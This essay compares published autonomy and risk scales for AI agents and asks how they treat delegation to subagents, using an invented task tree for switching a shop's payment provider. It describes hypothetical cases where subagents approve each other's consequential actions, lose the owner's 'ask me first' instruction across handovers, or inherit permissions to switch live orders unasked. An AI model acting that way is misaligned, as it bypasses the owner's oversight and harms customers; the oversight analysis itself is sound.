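In ADaPT, by contrast, a limit of 2 applies to the task tree itself, so B2 couldn't have subtasks. If the executor couldn't update all the calling code in one attempt, B2 would fail. B and R would then fail too, since they need all their parts to succeed, and the shop would keep its old payment provider.

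## What autonomy scales record about delegated work

Most published autonomy scales for AI agents grade how far an agent acts without the person it works for, and don't sort the agent's tasks. That works when one person gives one agent a job, but an agent that starts subagents both takes orders and gives them. Researchers have handled this in quite different ways, and some have left it open.

### Levels for one agent and one user

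*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to AI agents in general. Its six levels describe an agent's relation to its *principal*, whoever directs the agent. At A.0 the agent can only do what the principal dictates, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. An A.3 agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input "for critical determinations".

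J3016 lists the subtasks of driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to "the majority of tasks" without giving such a list, so whether an agent does the majority can depend on how finely it splits its work.

They also note that the principal is usually human but could be another AI system. They give no rule for a chain of principals. The agent handling refunds might be at A.4 relative to the agent that started it, but we couldn't tell from that alone whether the shop's owner controls either agent.

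Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add three more scales, for an agent's power to change its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks, and report the four grades side by side as a profile. Goal complexity comes closest to describing a task tree. A GC.3 agent breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly, while a GC.4 agent has to balance and sequence many subgoals that may themselves be hard. Neither grade depends on how many times the agent splits subgoals into further subgoals. A Waymo car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get GC.4.

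*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user. The user is an operator at L1, a collaborator at L2, a consultant at L3, an approver at L4 and an observer with an emergency off-switch at L5. The paper treats the level as a design decision, so the same model with the same tools can work at any of the five.

They define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so the definition covers delegation directly. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. Each link between agents can therefore have its own autonomy level.

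This is more precise than one level for everything, but it doesn't ensure that the owner is consulted. Suppose every task in the payment tree has its own L4 agent, which must get its user's approval before a consequential action. The agent correcting the rounding asks its user, which is the agent fixing the failing test, and that agent approves. Both agents have met the L4 requirement without contacting the owner. Claude Code doesn't accept an agent's message as the user's approval, but a buyer who knows only a product's level can't tell whether it allows this.

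Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as a government institute, issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment, and a new tool could invalidate it. For systems of several agents, they recommend mixing levels, because agents all at L1 would each wait for somebody to give them a task, while agents all at L5 might communicate so little that people couldn't easily steer or audit them. This advice is useful to a designer, but she can't use it to determine the level of the whole system.

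To check a level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help, then allow approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds often enough. The level is determined by the least help the agent needs to reach that point. An agent that gets help from its own subagents needs less from its user, so the result would describe the agent and its subagents together, even if the certificate lists only the top agent.

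### One grade for a whole system

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), grades whole systems on two five-level scales. C1 to C5 describe what a system can do, and A1 to A5 describe what the company allows it to do. Reviewers first assess capability, which sets a ceiling on permission, and then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable.

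One example from Zheng and colleagues is a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervisor agent passes work to four specialised subagents, each of which reasons for only three or four steps at a time. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the supervisor has one subagent find the gaps and another diagnose the cause from the logs, and then starts a repair job. The subagents are at C3, but Zheng and colleagues put the whole system at C4 because it breaks down a goal and coordinates the parts. The company runs it at A3, under supervision, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data.

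Their other example also has a supervisor and one layer of specialists, which answer questions from oil-field engineers. It gets only C3 because the supervisor sends each question to a suitable specialist and doesn't plan how to reach an open-ended goal. The company lets it only give advice (A2).

Counting layers wouldn't have distinguished these two systems, though the difference between them matters. The grades leave out other things an owner might want to know. For example, the system might still be C4 run at A3 if each of the four data subagents could start four more. Zheng and colleagues accept this deliberately because they want levels that still apply when technology changes. They therefore judge observable behaviour and decision-making authority and ignore how the system is built.

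*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) comes closest to scoring delegation. It scores an agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions, one of which is control over other agents. An agent that works alone gets 1, one that supervises others gets 2, and one that orchestrates "fleets" gets 3. The rubric doesn't specify how many agents make a fleet, so an agent with one subagent and an agent above five layers of subagents could both get 2.

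An agent that scores 3 on any of the twelve dimensions is rated high-risk. Liu and colleagues chose this rule because an average can hide a single high score. For example, an agent that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on the other eleven dimensions averages 14/12, or about 1.17, which would look harmless. A system of several agents gets the highest risk grade of any agent in it.

Taking the maximum grade is sensible for risk but would fail for capability. The highest grade among ExxonMobil's data subagents is C3, but together they make a C4 system. Even for risk, the maximum only shows that strict controls are needed somewhere. If one agent in the payment tree can irreversibly move every order, the whole job is high-risk, but the owner still has to find out which of the 14 tasks needs her attention.

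### Is there a three-tier scale for AI agents?

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares published ways of measuring agents. For autonomy, it covers the scales by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and by Feng and colleagues, as well as two others. Morris and colleagues base theirs on the agent's role, from tool to fully autonomous agent. The OECD bases its scale on whether a person decides, approves, can step in or plays no part. The paper classifies hierarchical planning under goal complexity. Its sections on autonomy and goals contain no measure of how deeply an agent delegates.

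Autonomy scales list the number of human interventions per step. If the owner intervenes three times over 14 steps, the result is 0.21, whether she checked the three riskiest steps or the three most trivial.

At least among research preprints, no scale seems to grade AI software agents separately on the strategic, tactical and operational tiers, though several come close. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe hierarchical task networks (HTNs) as having three levels of abstraction: strategic, tactical and operational. The formal definition of HTN planning has no such levels, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't use the three names in their own grades for goal complexity.

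*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a scale for automated experiments at large research facilities, calls its top two levels "strategic agency". At Level 4 the system manages the strategy of an experimental campaign, while a person can veto major changes. "Strategic" therefore marks a high level of autonomy on this scale, whereas in Michon's model it describes a class of work, which a machine could do well or badly regardless of how well it steers.

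*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) is the closest in form because it describes strategic and tactical autonomy separately within a level. At Level 3, for example, the strategic software writes full battle plans for the user's approval, while the tactical software helps the user forecast what missions will need. A similar scale could be written for office agents, but this one is for spacecraft, and its creators expect it to be useful in marketing.

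*Data Agents* (2026) presents a scale, modelled on J3016, for agents that work with databases. The job of arranging the sequence of work moves from a person at L2 to the agent, under supervision, at L3. The scale therefore records who chose the subtasks, but only once for the whole job. In the payment tree, it would cover the split of R but none of the five splits below it.

### Two older methods that follow the task hierarchy

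Engineers working on military and industrial robots dealt with hierarchies of tasks long before language models. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, for many kinds of unmanned systems. Its three axes are the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and independence from people. Evaluators score the subtasks of a mission and combine the scores. *Characterizing Unmanned System Autonomy* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2007) offers the framework to practitioners for setting requirements and evaluating robots.

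Combining the scores is the difficult part. As an invented example, suppose we score only independence, from 0 to 10, on the eight leaves of the payment tree and take a plain average. Moving all orders scores 2 because the owner must approve it, and the other seven leaves score 10 each because the agent does them alone. The average is 72/8 = 9. It would also be 9 if the owner approved only the collection of the old contract's terms and the agent moved the orders by itself.

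Weights can fix this. If moving all orders counts for half the total, the first arrangement scores 6.0 and the second about 9.4. But someone has to choose the weights, and the list of subtasks isn't complete until the run ends. With the plain average, even the failed refund test makes the agent look more independent. If the test had passed, the tree would have had six leaves and the first arrangement would have scored only 8.7.

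In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) compare a person supervising machines with a coach whose team shares a book of plays. The coach can call a whole play by name or spell out parts of it. They argue that a supervisor and her machines need a shared hierarchical model of the task, so that she can delegate at any point in it. A "level of automation" then becomes a pattern of roles and authorisations across the tasks, which they do not combine into a single level. They built a prototype for planning the missions of uninhabited air vehicles.

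With such a system, the shop's owner could hand the agent all the work on the payment code (B), have it run the trial and report back (C1), and keep the final move of all orders (C2) for herself. Nobody would have to assign the whole arrangement a single level.

The shared model is the weakness, because players learn the plays before the match, whereas the payment agent writes most of its subtasks during the run. The owner can't reserve "fix a failing test" for herself before the test has failed. She could instead reserve a kind of action, such as anything that changes what a customer pays. That rule works wherever the action occurs in the task tree, as long as someone or something recognises it.

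| Source | What gets a grade | What happens when there are several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | one system and its principal | no rule for combining |
| Feng and colleagues | one agent and its user | each agent has its own level |
| Zheng and colleagues | the composed system | one grade for capability, one for permission |
| Liu and colleagues | each agent, on twelve dimensions | the highest risk grade applies to all |
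| ALFUS | subtasks of a mission | evaluators combine the scores |
| Miller and Parasuraman | nothing; they list who may do which task | the list stays a list |

### How much of the payment tree an approval covers

If the owner approves the agent's choice of subtasks before the agent acts on it, how much she controls depends on how far down the task tree she approves these choices.

| She approves splits down to depth | Planning nodes approved | Share | Tasks she knows about |
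|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 1 of 6 | 4 of 14 |
| 1 | R, B, C | 3 of 6 | 8 of 14 |
| 2 | also B2 | 4 of 6 | 10 of 14 |
| 3 | also B2b | 5 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| 4 | also B2b2 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 |

If she approves only the main plan, she sees three headings: collect the terms, rewrite the code, switch the orders. If she approves down to depth 1, she also learns whether the agent will run a trial before it moves everything, and she can object if it won't.

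A seller could say of both arrangements that the owner keeps the strategic decisions. That is true if "strategic" means R alone, as it does when we sort by depth or by position. When we sort by height, B, B2 and B2b are strategic too, and the owner would have to approve splits down to depth 3. Most published levels don't separate the two arrangements either. In both, the agent does most tasks alone and needs the owner for critical decisions, which is level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

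More approvals aren't always better. At depth 4 she would be approving an agent's plan to repair one test, after the run has already reached that point. Feng and colleagues worry that users who have lost interest will approve whatever appears, and someone who has just clicked through five plans is likely to do the same.

### Consequence does not follow depth

Counting approvals gives all planning nodes equal weight, although some matter more than others. Tasks also don't become less important further down the tree.

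| Task | Depth | Who feels it | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: collect the old contract's terms | 1 | nobody | there is nothing to undo |
| C1: trial on 1% of orders | 2 | one order in a hundred | it can switch back, but not for payments already taken |
| C2: move all orders | 2 | every order | as for the trial |
| correct the rounding | 5 | every later refund | the code easily, refunds already paid less so |

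The trial and the full move are both leaves at depth 2, although the full move affects a hundred times as many orders. The rounding correction is at the deepest level of the tree and changes how much money customers get back. An owner who approves everything down to depth 1 would catch the full move but miss the rounding correction.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses separate five-level scales for how much a person is involved and how far the agent's actions reach. Reversibility belongs with the actions, since it depends on what the tool does and what a rollback requires. The owner becomes responsible for the order switch when she signs it, but her signature doesn't make the switch easier to reverse.

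Zheng and colleagues count an AI coding agent's saved changes as reversible, because the earlier version is still there, and commands to a chemical plant as irreversible. Restoring the earlier version would undo the rounding correction in the shop's code, but it wouldn't correct refunds already paid using the new code. Liu and colleagues sensibly score reversibility and the extent of possible harm separately, and neither score depends on how many agents stand between the owner and the action.

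### Five handovers

Depth matters more for instructions and permissions. If every split in the payment tree goes to subagents, the owner's request passes from R's agent to B's, then through the agents for B2, B2b and B2b2 to the agent that corrects the rounding. After the owner gives the request to R's agent, it is handed over five more times.

Suppose she said at the start, "Ask me before you change what customers pay or get back." Each parent writes its child's goal in its own words, and may leave this out because it seems irrelevant to fixing a test. If each handover has an independent 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it reaches the last agent after five handovers is 77% (0.95⁵). The 95% is invented, and real omissions probably aren't independent, but an instruction that has to be repeated at each handover has more chances to get lost in a deeper tree.

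Software can copy permissions perfectly, so a subagent can end up with more of them than it needs. If each subagent inherits all of its parent's permissions, an agent tracing a failed test is also able to switch live orders. Permissions narrow at each level of delegation if the parent passes on only those the subtask needs. Two products with the same depth limit can handle permissions in completely different ways.

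When delegated work goes wrong, someone has to trace the failure back through the chain of delegation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) treats the number of agents and their autonomy as separate properties, and warns that work distributed over several agents is harder to trace to any one of them. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends logging each agent's actions so investigators can trace them to directives from above, as in a company where each layer reports to the next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the law on human agents, including its rules on delegation to subagents, could help with this.

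ExxonMobil's data system has a practical version of this, which passes the user's identity through the supervisor to the tool, so the tool can identify the user a subagent is acting for. The system also keeps audit records that nobody can alter. Liu and colleagues also mention earlier protocols for *authenticated delegation*, which let people guide an agent's authority.

The identity an action runs under doesn't establish who decided on it. In the payment case, a perfect log would show that the rounding correction ran under the owner's name. Only the whole chain of instructions would show that she never heard of it, and at which handover her request to be asked was lost.

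### Reasons to leave depth out of a scale

This does not mean that an autonomy scale should have a grade for depth. A scale is meant to be coarse because lawyers, engineers and risk officers have to reach the same answer about the same system, and Zheng and colleagues argue that they will ignore or misapply a scheme with too many distinctions. They also have a point about stability, because a level based on Claude Code's default depth limit would have kept changing in 2026 even for a customer whose work stayed the same.

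Depth also depends partly on how the system is built, since one agent with a long enough memory could do the whole payment job without starting any others. A low depth can therefore mean that the job needed little splitting or that all the splitting happened inside an agent, where it wasn't visible.

The strongest practical objection is that companies would redesign their products to get better scores. If a depth of 3 put a product in a stricter class, its maker could fold the lower layers into a single agent, or have a script start all the agents from the top. Either change would improve the product's score but hide some of the delegation that the rule was meant to expose. The owner would see less of the planning, and separate permissions for each subtask would be harder to enforce.

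These are good arguments against *grading* depth, but weaker ones against recording it. A car's registration papers list its weight, which is useful to bridge engineers, without implying that lighter cars are better. Similarly, an owner who knows that her request may pass through five agents has a reason to check that her instructions reach the last one intact. How much she needs the figure depends on where the controls are. If a tool blocks changes to payment code without her approval, the number of agents makes little difference. If the only safeguard is an instruction that agents are supposed to pass on, each extra layer adds a risk that it will be lost or changed.

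### A short profile

A product could be described by four settings instead of a single level: its depth limit, how many active children each agent may have, where a person must approve, and which permissions subagents inherit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already use four grades, and Liu and colleagues twelve, to describe an agent's powers and risks. These settings would instead describe how an agent delegates.

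Here are two invented set-ups for the payment job.

| | Set-up 1 | Set-up 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | 1 | 5 |
| Active children per agent | 3 | 5 |
| A person approves | the main plan | the main plan, and any release of code or switch of orders that affects payments |
| Subagents inherit | all the main agent's permissions | permission to read files and edit copies |

Both set-ups could have the same autonomy level, because in both the agent does most of the work and asks about some of it. Set-up 1 is probably more dangerous for this shop, even though it looks much safer by depth or by the maximum number of active subagents (3 against 3,905). The agent rewriting the payment code can correct the rounding and put the correction into use without asking, and it can also switch the orders. In set-up 2, the correction may come from an agent five layers down, but it can't reach customers until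 a person approves it.

This owner therefore learns more from the last two lines of the profile than from the first two. She can still use the first two to estimate cost and to know how many agents' records she may have to read after a failure. They also show how important the inheritance rule is, because a careless rule does more harm when thousands of agents can share a permission.

A buyer could get the profile before the first run, but not the heights or the number of splits. Some of the profile may be available without relying on the maker's word. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reports a pilot in which researchers rated agent applications by inspecting their code without running them. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how an agent and its user interact. That is a serious problem for judging whether an agent asks for help at the right moments, but less of one for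 checking a depth limit or a list of inherited permissions, provided these are fixed settings that the model can't change.

The entry on approvals would be the hardest to trust. The table's rule, "any change that affects payments", works only if something recognises such a change, and Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. A fixed block on releasing certain files is easier to check, but it misses harmful changes made elsewhere. The profile should therefore state whether software enforces the approval or the process relies on the agent to ask.

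The four lines also omit splits that an agent makes within its own context and messages between agents on different branches. They give limits, but an owner might prefer to know what usually happens. After each run, a maker could add the depth reached and the number of plans a person approved, such as 1 of 6. Because profiles have no single order from low to high, a company can't forbid everything above a certain grade. It would have to decide which features it objects to, which takes longer than checking a level. Nobody appears to have tested whether buyers would choose better with such a profile than with a level.
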